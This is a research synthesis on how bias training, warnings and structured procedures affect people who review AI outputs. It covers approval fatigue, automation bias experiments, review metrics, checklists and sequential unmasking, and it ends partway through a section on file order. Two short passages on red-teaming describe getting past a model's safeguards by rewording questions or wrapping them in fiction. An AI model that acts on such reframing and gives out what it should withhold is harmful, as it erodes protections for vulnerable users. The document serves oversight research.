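# Bias training and structured procedures for people who review AI outputs

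## What reviewers of AI outputs do and how their reliability is measured

In human review of AI, people check what an AI system produces, or how it behaves, before others rely on it. Software developers approve the actions of coding assistants, clinicians correct machine-drafted notes, and AI companies look for faults in their own models before release. Reviewers also make mistakes, accepting wrong answers that look right and rejecting good ones. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have long tried to reduce such errors in judgment with courses about bias and with written step-by-step procedures. This report is about how far those methods help people who check AI.

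### Output review and red-teaming

In output review, a person examines what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. For example, under manual review, Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

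That figure is weak evidence by itself, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The software blog Hyrax describes a more informative test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, or 13.6%. It reports that the share they stopped fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was not a disinterested party, since it was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier.

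Red-teaming means deliberately probing an AI system to find harmful or faulty behaviour before others do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes it as an exercise in which people or automated systems play the adversary. The report also cites testing that illustrates such probing, in which evaluators asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions related to suicide. All three reliably refused high-risk questions about method and answered very low-risk factual ones, but they differed on questions in between, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the United States. A red-teamer would focus on these intermediate questions, rewording them or placing them in a story until a model gave an answer it should have withheld.

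A reviewer judges items they are given, so their decisions can be scored out of a hundred. A red-teamer has to create the items, and nobody knows how many faults there are to find. If a red-teamer finds nothing in a day, the system may be sound or the tester may be short of ideas. Scoring a red-teamer out of a hundred is possible only if somebody planted a known number of faults beforehand.

In practice the tasks overlap, because some faults in an output are omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch, though, because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates two conditions for noticing any problem. The cue has to be accessible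 in time, and the person has to be able to pick it out. Bias training cannot provide the missing cue when a clinician no longer remembers the consultation and has no recording.

### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, where they act on its wrong advice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, and give more weight to, evidence for what one already believes. It can affect a reviewer who expects the output to be right, as well as a red-teamer who has settled on a theory of where the weakness lies and tests nothing else.

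Overreliance is the act of accepting an AI output that is wrong. Either bias can cause it, but so can ignorance, haste or a hard task.

Bengio and colleagues report evidence on automation bias from older automated systems in aviation and from AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. People follow bad advice because they overlook signs of error or believe the machine is better than they are, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

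In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these values themselves, which let them control where the errors fell. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The extra typing led people to let more errors through but also to reject fewer correct values. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

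Participants' attitudes to AI seem to have mattered more than the design of the task. Among the 1,230 who had earlier answered a survey on AI, those who liked AI missed more errors, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong also made no difference, which is hard to square with the statement by Bengio and colleagues that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour.

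Much of the overreliance in this experiment may have had little to do with bias. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typos, but only 31% of those that involved the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Someone who doesn't understand those rules will miss such errors, however suspicious they are.

Isolating automation bias requires comparing how people respond to the same advice from a machine and from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a comparison with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had, then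 measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the deserved one.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if the grade was labelled as the AI's. They missed the fair grade by an average of 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and regions, the difference grows to 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Since the list made the fair grade easy to work out, lack of knowledge cannot explain why teachers deferred more to the AI when the grade was too harsh.

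Other experts trust AI too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to estimate the chance that a patient had a urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a test result. The result came from either a familiar urine dipstick or a hypothetical AI tool, which the researchers described as equally accurate. Physicians revised their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI, and roughly a third barely revised them. This distrust also affected treatment, as physicians were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative result from the AI than after a negative dipstick. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did no better with them on average.

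The doctors in these two studies were judging a probability, which differs somewhat from passing or failing a finished output. Still, the results together complicate any simple remedy. Training that only made people more suspicious of AI would probably have helped the Greek teachers with their harsh grades, but it would have made the Danish physicians' judgments worse.

### Why accuracy is not enough

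The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. A good reviewer has a high catch rate and a low false rejection rate.

The study by Kahn and colleagues shows how easily a rate can be calculated over the wrong set of trials. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public on a task of identifying aircraft. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but those are shares of all the trials counted, including the ones where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates from their statistical model are 18.2% and 8.3%. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably greatly overstates how much people distrusted the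 AI. The count for the public covers 1,592 trials, about as many as all the easier trials in which an AI gave advice, so it seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

There is also a floor against which to judge any reviewer. The deference baseline is the accuracy a reviewer would reach by accepting every output, and it equals the accuracy of the AI itself. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false rejection rate, and count the rejection of a wrong output as a correct decision. Then:

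accuracy of the review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The review beats the baseline only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). The catch rate has to be more than three times the false rejection rate if the AI is right 75% of the time, and more than nineteen times if it is right 95% of the time. It therefore becomes harder for a human check to add accuracy as the AI improves. In *Bias in the Loop*, sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, but four of the seven suggestions used to score them were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of only 43%, so the test favoured suspicious reviewers.

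If an AI gets 75 of 100 outputs right, a reviewer who accepts everything is 75% accurate. A second reviewer, who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 20% of the correct outputs, is also 75% accurate, with 15 errors caught and 60 correct outputs accepted. Their results differ if a missed error carries ten penalty points and a wrong rejection carries one. The first reviewer misses 25 errors, for a total of 250 points. The second misses 10 errors and wrongly rejects 15 outputs, for a total of 115. The table adds two more reviewers.

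| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy | Cost per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 75% | 250 |
| Selective | 60% | 20% | 75% | 115 |
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 65% | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 25% | 75 |

Accuracy alone therefore cannot rank reviewers or the procedures they follow, and with these penalties it nearly reverses the ranking. If rejecting everything gives the lowest total penalty, as in the bottom row, then one unit is too small a penalty for a wrong rejection, because it leaves out the loss of whatever the AI was there to do. Any ranking of review procedures depends on such penalties and on how often the AI is wrong.

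Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise, distinguishes sensitivity from threshold. Sensitivity is a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold is how much evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this distinction to AI-assisted decisions. Under the theory's standard model, the selective and suspicious reviewers are equally sensitive, but the suspicious one rejects on less evidence. The best threshold depends on the situation. In the model of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the human, and can reduce it when the AI is less accurate. When a new procedure raises both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, it may have only lowered reviewers' thresholds without making them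 better at spotting errors. The required typing in *Bias in the Loop* seems to have raised the threshold instead, since reviewers rejected fewer right values and fewer wrong ones.

Reviewers can also be measured on calibration, which is how closely their confidence that outputs are right matches how often they are right. If a calibrated reviewer is 80% sure of each of a hundred outputs, about eighty of them are right. Calibration is useful, but a reviewer who knows that the AI is right 75% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by giving every output a 75% chance, without knowing which outputs are wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object on similar grounds to measuring how much people trust an AI or how often they agree with it. Someone who agrees with an accurate AI most of the time may just be complying.

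### The person, the procedure or the conditions

Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies, published since 2018, that met their criteria and measured people's reliance on AI advice against whether the advice was correct. By their count, attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so it is quite uncertain whether the findings apply to professionals.

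Attempts to make reviewers more reliable could broadly change the person, the procedure or the working conditions. For the developer clicking through approvals, changing the person could mean training about automation bias and practice at resisting it. Changing the procedure could mean having the developer write down what a command will do before the approve button appears. Researchers have run experiments with steps of this kind, and with opposing arguments, on people reviewing AI outputs. Changing the conditions could mean sending fewer prompts per session or asking a second developer to judge the same command independently. The question is which of these changes raises the catch rate without an equal rise in false rejections, and whether the gain lasts after the experiment ends.

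## The case for training the reviewer

Debiasing training is instruction or practice meant to make a person less prone to named biases in later judgments. The main argument for it is that a written procedure covers only the situations its author foresaw. A checklist for reviewing code may include deleted files and exposed passwords, but it won't help with a kind of fault its author had never met. Someone who has learned to look for evidence against their first impression can do that with any output. The advantage should be largest in red-teaming, where the faults worth finding are often not on any list. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, argue more generally that training suits settings where nobody has changed, or can change, the incentives or the design of the task.

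Training also takes little time per judgment. The course that Sellier and colleagues tested took 80 to 100 minutes. A reviewer who judges 200 outputs a day gets through 10,000 in fifty working days, so ninety minutes of training adds about half a second per output. A compulsory step that added ten seconds to each review would take nearly 28 hours over the same period. Trained reviewers also need time to look for contrary evidence, but they can spend it on the outputs that seem to need it.

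This argument assumes that the effect lasts for those fifty days and transfers to tasks unlike the ones in the course. Sellier and colleagues recount that early courses improved reasoning in the areas they taught, but the gains often didn't carry over to new problems unless the training was as long as a statistics course or the trainees knew someone was testing them.

### What the training contains

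The course in their experiment was a video game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, in which players search for a neighbour caught up in a fraud at a pharmaceutical company. In each of the three episodes, players first make decisions, some of which are prone to confirmation bias. Experts then define the bias and explain how to counter it, using examples such as the intelligence analysts who concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Players then see how biased their decisions were and how they could have avoided the error. Each episode ends with practice problems and immediate feedback.

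The main skill such courses teach is to "consider the opposite". Before settling on an answer, a person asks what would be true if it were wrong, and looks for that. The game teaches a similar skill, searching for disconfirming evidence, partly through a logic puzzle about testing a rule. Suppose the rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people turn over a card showing an even number, which can't break the rule, and ignore the card showing an odd number, which would break it if there were a vowel on the back. A developer faces a similar choice when a coding assistant reports that a function now handles every valid date. Testing 29 February is more useful than testing a few ordinary dates, which would probably work even if the report were false.

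Players also practise finding causes. A cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour has turned out well, and they have to find out whether the honey was responsible. They can test this by baking another cake with sugar instead of honey and keeping the other two ingredients the same. A red-teamer could test a prompt that got past a model's safeguards the same way, by removing the fictional framing, keeping the rest, and seeing whether the prompt still works. In a third exercise, players who suspect that someone is an extravert learn to ask questions that would bring out signs of introversion.

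*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) describes a much longer course, a semester of critical thinking for undergraduates. The teacher introduces each rule with a case so easy that most students see the mistake themselves, such as someone who blames chocolate for acne after eating one candy bar. The students then commit to the rule, in this case that a correlation alone doesn't establish a cause. For the rest of the semester they work through harder cases, mixed with cases that call for other rules. When a student misses one, the teacher reminds them of the rule they agreed to.

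Courses can also be very short. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* (2022) describes an online course in which people answer three questions that demonstrate common biases, read the right answers with explanations, and write down what they learned.

### Why naming a bias does little

All of these courses make trainees work on problems, which takes more effort than telling them that confirmation bias exists. The effort seems necessary because people don't notice the bias as it happens. In a 1998 review, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson described confirmation bias as mostly unwitting, meaning that people select and use evidence one-sidedly without intending to or knowing that they do. A reviewer can therefore know the term and still not notice when it applies to them. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) adds that people are generally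 unaware of how biased they are. This is presumably why the game gives players feedback on their own decisions, since people who think of bias as other people's problem have little reason to change until they see their own mistakes.

People may also know a rule but fail to recognise when to use it. *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised this objection. He thought that long training might enable people to reason when something cues them to, but that the world doesn't provide the cues. An AI output that needs a second look usually resembles the ones that don't. Practice on varied problems is meant to make up for the missing cue, which is why Bishop and colleagues mix their cases.

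Finally, reviewers can know the name of a bias without knowing how to correct for it. Those who hear that people trust AI too much may reject more outputs, both good and bad. Looking for an input that would make a function fail is more useful, because the result will differ between good and bad code.

Some evidence supports this preference for practice. In *Change my mind*, a University of Queensland press release about a large review of trials, the psychologist Michael Noetel says hands-on practice and feedback work better than lessons that only explain what bias is.

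### A test on business students

Sellier and colleagues tested whether trainees would use the skill without a reminder. The business school HEC Paris offered the game free to graduate students in three programmes, who signed up for sessions spread over twenty days. In one of their regular courses, the same students worked alone on a business case not listed in the syllabus. Different staff ran the game and the case, and nobody mentioned a connection. The researchers excluded students who might have known the case. Of the remaining 290, 182 had played the game before the case and 108 had not.

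The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the payoffs favour racing. One graph plots past engine failures against temperature and seems inconclusive. A second graph, with a different scale, plots the races that had no failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

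Of the untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones, so most students made the wrong choice even after training. The drop is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate (13.4 / 72.2 = 0.186). The 2019 journal version of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* and the authors' 2024 article both give the drop as 29%. The paper's abstract on the website of the Association for Psychological Science, the society behind the journal, now gives 19%, which the data support.

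The timetable determined who was trained before the case, which is weaker than random assignment because keener or more careful students may have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the training may have caused that. The effect remained after controlling for this score, grades, work experience and English. It also appeared among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case, where 48.0% of those trained before it chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those trained after it. However, the listed controls don't include degree programme, and classes ran the case on dates up to six weeks apart, so differences between programmes could still have affected the result.

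The students' written reasons suggest how the training worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 versus 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 versus 1.08, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The course had taught them to look for contrary evidence, but the clearer change was that they argued less for what they already favoured. An output reviewer would need to do more than this, because rejecting a wrong answer usually requires finding what is wrong with it. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have written their reasons to fit a decision they had already made.

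A more serious limit is that the case had one right answer, the cautious one. In terms of output review, the experiment measured a catch rate but not a false rejection rate. Training that made students warier of every risky venture would have produced the same result as training that made them better at reading the graphs. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule out greater wariness by controlling for how confident students were in their decisions, and the effect remained. But confidence in a decision isn't the same as willingness to take a risk. A second case, in which racing was the better choice, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

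The experiment provides little evidence about how much of the effect remains after a delay. Among the 125 students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had trained 43 to 52 days before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and concluded that the effect was no weaker after the longer gap. However, with only 57 students in the longer-gap group, its 63.2% is also hard to distinguish statistically from the 72.2% of untrained students who chose to race.

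### What the average trial finds

The field test is a single experiment. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what to expect from training in general. The review found 54 randomised trials of debiasing education, with 10,941 participants. Across 160 results from 41 of those trials, training reduced bias by an estimated g = 0.26 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39).

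*g* is expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. If half of untrained students fell for a particular trick question, about 40% of trained students would, or between 35% and 44% across the interval. The drop that Sellier and colleagues found comes to about 0.33 by a standard conversion, so it is fairly typical.

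That improvement is real but small, and the estimate may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when unsuccessful trials are less likely to be published. They leave open whether the gains carry over from the classroom to real decisions.

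Some biases are also easier to reduce than others. In the university's press release, Swaryandini says overconfidence is relatively easy to shift and explains that people rarely get proper feedback on their judgments. The representativeness heuristic proved harder to shift. People using it judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical example, and neglect how common it is. A reviewer who passes an answer because it looks like a correct one is doing something similar, so the difficulty of changing this habit is a bad sign for output review.

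Longer training may achieve more. Bishop and colleagues compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes, 397 in all. The class reduced four of five biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations: honouring sunk costs, inferring cause from correlation, ignoring regression to the mean and overlooking opportunity costs. The difference was still there 16 months later. An effect of 0.8 would put the average trained student ahead of nearly 80% of the others. The class didn't reduce the fifth bias, the gambler's fallacy that tails is due after a run of heads. However, students had chosen their own classes, and the four biases that improved have no obvious link to accepting a machine's answer. A whole semester also costs more than shorter training, and low cost is part of what makes training attractive.

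### Warning people about AI errors

A warning is the quickest intervention of this kind, since it takes a few seconds to read. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested two warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. For the first 60 samples, they saw recommendations they believed came from an AI. Ten were wrong, all on samples with the same 60/40 split of colours. The researchers then told participants that the AI was off and gave them 25 more samples to judge alone.

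In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people online, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI throughout. The table shows how people did on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

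| Experiment | Group | People | Correct while AI was on | Correct after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 64 | 87% | 93% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 52 | 80% | 87% |
| 1 | Told nothing | 59 | 71% | 81% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 83% | 86% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 70% | 72% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 68% | 85% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 65% | 76% |
| 3 | Warning, never had AI | 78 | 96% | 94% |

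For the groups with AI, the fourth column is a catch rate. In the second experiment, the general warning raised it by about 13 points. Participants rejected correct advice only about 1% or 2% of the time, with or without the warning. So the warning didn't simply make people suspicious of everything, although this task made it unusually easy to see when the AI was right. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did best, but it differed reliably only from the group told nothing, and only in the second half of the AI's errors. The two framings of the same accuracy did not differ significantly.

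The third experiment used the same warning and task, but the warned group's advantage while the AI was on shrank to 3 points, which was not significant. People who never saw the AI's advice got 96% of these samples right, so participants knew enough to catch the errors and lost accuracy mostly by deferring. Once the AI was off, the warned and unwarned groups still did not differ significantly, and that is the comparison that would show an effect of the warning. Vicente and Matute nonetheless see a benefit at that stage, because only the unwarned group still differed significantly from the group that had never had AI.

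Together, the experiments suggest that a warning can help but isn't reliable. Vicente and Matute cite an earlier study by Vered and colleagues in which people followed wrong advice despite a warning, and they don't know why the results differ. They also caution that a warning can make people trust a good system less, citing work by Gaba and colleagues in which participants' trust in a fair model fell after they read that it might be biased.

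### Whether awareness is enough

European law relies partly on overseers being aware of their own bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in healthcare. The article, as quoted in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026), calls for developers to build these systems so that overseers can stay aware that they may accept the output automatically or rely on it too much. The Act's term for this tendency is automation bias.

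The requirement does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it did so in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. The trade association Leaseurope says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the amendments as mainly about deadlines and the powers of authorities, so the wording on automation bias is probably unchanged.

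The case for making reviewers aware of bias is respectable. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) quotes the decision researchers Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, who call awareness the best protection against psychological traps. But the same passage goes beyond awareness and recommends a procedure, building tests into the decision process to uncover errors before they affect a judgment.

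Vicente and Matute's experiments show that awareness of an AI's errors can achieve little by itself. In the third experiment, about 85% of the warned participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice. Their average estimate of its error rate was 20%, close to the true 17%, but they still followed about a third of the wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, the group that read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate most accurately but also made the most errors.

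If Article 14 asks only for awareness, a provider could perhaps satisfy this part of it with an on-screen notice. Vicente and Matute object that the legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the competencies that overseers need. The research on training suggests a more demanding way to meet the same requirement, in which overseers review real outputs that include known errors, are each shown which errors they missed and which correct outputs they rejected, and repeat the exercise with new material.

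## The case for building structure into the review

Even a well-trained overseer has to remember the training at the right moment, perhaps on the hundredth output of the afternoon. A written procedure can supply the cue that Kahneman thought was missing. A developer who has to describe a command before approving it must think about its effects, even if they are untrained, tired or suspect nothing.

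A procedure also stays in place when a trained reviewer resigns and takes their training with them. A new colleague can use the same checklist on the first day. After a bad output gets through, the team can add a question that would have caught it, and everyone will use that question in their next review.

The third advantage of structure is that it leaves a record. A completed form shows, at least roughly, what the reviewer did with a particular output, which a certificate from a bias course doesn't. *AIRA* (2026), an inspection form for AI-generated code, has reviewers mark each check as pass, fail or unknown, and give the file, line number and a description for every fail. On the most important checks, an "unknown" counts as a provisional fail until someone has tested the running code, so a reviewer who can't tell doesn't approve the code by default. However, the validation studies in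 *AIRA* examine faults in AI-written code, so they don't show whether the form makes anyone a better reviewer.

Lavinda (2026) states the general view most bluntly in *Known Good, Known Bad*, under the heading "Human oversight must be procedural". To counter overreliance, Lavinda proposes a fixed series of steps. The reviewer first establishes the right answer independently. They then give the AI a correct case and a copy with one known error, and compare how it responds to a routine request and to an explicit request for errors. They recompute every quantity from the inputs, quote the passage where the AI went wrong, and record which system they used and when. This is still a position rather than a finding about people, because Lavinda tried the steps in six conversations with ChatGPT and didn't test any human reviewers.

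### Changing the decision instead of the person

Psychologists distinguish between two ways of reducing bias, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) calls debiasing and choice architecture. Debiasing gives people awareness, training or tools to counter bias in their own thinking. Choice architecture changes how a decision is structured or how information is presented, so that people can decide better without extra effort. A familiar example is enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out.

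Fasolo and colleagues found 100 experiments on the two approaches, published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 62 tested choice architecture, 32 tested debiasing and six combined them. The evidence for structure comes more often from real settings, with 22 field experiments against five for debiasing. None of the 100 compared the two approaches directly, so they don't establish that structure works better than training.

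These results are also hard to apply to output review because choice architecture, in the strict sense, needs a designer who already knows the better option and makes it easier to choose. Nobody can do that for a single AI output, since a designer who knew which outputs were wrong wouldn't need a reviewer. The designer can still change the layout, order and grouping of what the reviewer sees. But most review procedures also make the reviewer think, and Fasolo and colleagues class a checklist that prompts deliberation as a form of debiasing. The success of pension defaults is therefore poor evidence for checklists, which need evidence of their own.

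Fasolo and colleagues also propose that choice architecture suits simple, stable decisions, while debiasing suits complex or unfamiliar ones. This is a hypothesis for future experiments, but it seems plausible for AI. If it holds, choice architecture would probably suit approving routine commands, and debiasing would probably suit judging whether a new model's odd behaviour is dangerous.

Compulsory steps can also backfire, as required typing did in *Bias in the Loop*, probably because it made accepting an output easier than rejecting it. Any work a procedure adds should be about the same for both choices.

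### Five kinds of procedure

Review procedures change different things, and each change targets a different error. The table gives an example of each for people reviewing AI-written code.

| What the procedure does | Example | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the judgment into parts | Answer separate questions about inputs, deleted files and passwords | Letting a good overall impression stand in for checking |
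| Controls the order of information | Read the original request before the AI's account of its work | Interpreting the evidence to fit a conclusion already seen |
| Requires an alternative | Write down another possible cause of the bug the AI says it fixed | Settling on the first plausible answer |
| Assigns someone to dissent | Have one colleague argue against using the code | Doubts that nobody voices |
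| Gives reviewers different things to look for | One person checks security, another looks for missing functions | Several people finding the same obvious faults |

Analysis of competing hypotheses, the matrix method from intelligence work, both splits the judgment into parts and requires reviewers to consider alternatives. Cognitive forcing often controls the order of steps, for example by requiring reviewers to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

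### Splitting the judgment into parts

One of Lavinda's test cases shows why a single overall judgment can miss an error. A report of a student chemistry experiment listed 2.75 litres of one ingredient instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT accepted the figure, worked out that another ingredient would run out first, and calculated a yield of 51.2%. The correct yield for the real experiment was about 55.5%, close enough that a reviewer who looked only at the final number would have seen nothing odd. Requiring the reviewer to check the quantities, then which ingredient runs out first, then the arithmetic would have given them a good chance of noticing that no teaching laboratory uses litres of that ingredient.

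When Lavinda asked ChatGPT to look again, it spotted the wrong unit but kept the wrong yield. A checklist for AI corrections should therefore have separate items for whether the AI found the error and whether it fixed it.

The main objection to checklists and similar aids comes from medicine. *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of attempts to make diagnoses more accurate by reducing bias. The interventions gave doctors a tool, taught them about biases or taught them strategies for resisting bias, and results were mixed for all three types. None of the studies looked at decisions in a clinical setting or reported a long-term follow-up. *Debiasing health-related judgments and decision making* (Ludolph and Schulz, 2018) is a little more positive, finding that most of the interventions it reviewed were partially successful.

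Part of the explanation may be that a reminder can't replace knowledge. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't think of it when filling in a form's section on other possible diagnoses. The reviewers in *Bias in the Loop* who didn't understand the rules on company emissions were in the same position. A checklist should help most when people know how to spot an error but wouldn't think to look for it.

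Two code review trials fit this explanation, one in which a checklist did not help and one in which it did. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code containing security vulnerabilities. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers tailored it to the code and its vulnerabilities.

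The second trial had a better result. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) gave developers three review tasks. Some worked without help, some had a checklist, and some had a guided checklist that also laid out a review strategy. According to Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, the study had 70 participants and showed that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient. On complex code, however, the simple checklist led to better results than the guided one, which brought no gain in efficiency. Wurzel Gonçalves attributes this to the guided checklist limiting people's own approach.

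The trials' results probably differ because their comparison groups received different amounts of guidance. In the trial by Braz and colleagues, the comparison group had been told in one sentence to look for security problems, and that instruction seems to have provided most of the benefit a checklist could. The comparison group in the second trial had no guidance. The second trial's participants were also inexperienced at reviewing code, as Horizons notes, so they had more to gain from being shown how.

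*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may reduce performance on simpler ones. A reviewer who could have seen the fault at a glance may instead spend time on questions that don't apply.

Even a checklist that works takes time. The ten-second step in the earlier example added nearly 28 hours over 10,000 outputs. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 500 of those outputs are wrong, and a step that raised the catch rate by 12 percentage points would catch 60 more of them. That is about 28 minutes of work per extra error caught. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same step would catch only 12 more errors, at well over two hours each. The step may also lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a medical record but not for a draft email, so it makes sense to keep the longer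 checklists for outputs where an error would have serious consequences.

### Controlling what the reviewer sees first

Forensic scientists have a procedure called sequential unmasking, which the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror has developed and promoted. A fingerprint examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Someone who sees the suspect's print first may find its features in a smudge. The notes also make any later change to the description of the mark obvious. The examiner also doesn't hear about irrelevant facts that could suggest the answer, such as a confession.

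The concern behind sequential unmasking, that context can sway experts, is well founded. In experiments by Dror and colleagues, some fingerprint examiners reversed their earlier conclusions about the same prints after hearing a misleading story about the case. These experiments do not show that sequential unmasking makes experts more accurate.

The procedure has a counterpart in output review. A clinician could listen to the recording of a consultation and note the main findings before opening the AI's draft. Someone checking an AI's summary of a contract could read the relevant clauses before the summary. The clinician's notes would also make it easier to spot findings that the draft omits. However, going through the source first uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

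Software developers have studied a simpler effect of order, where people pay less attention to whatever comes last. Code review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports the best-known experiment, with 106 participants. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) summarises the 2022 results, saying that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last and spent much less time on the later files.

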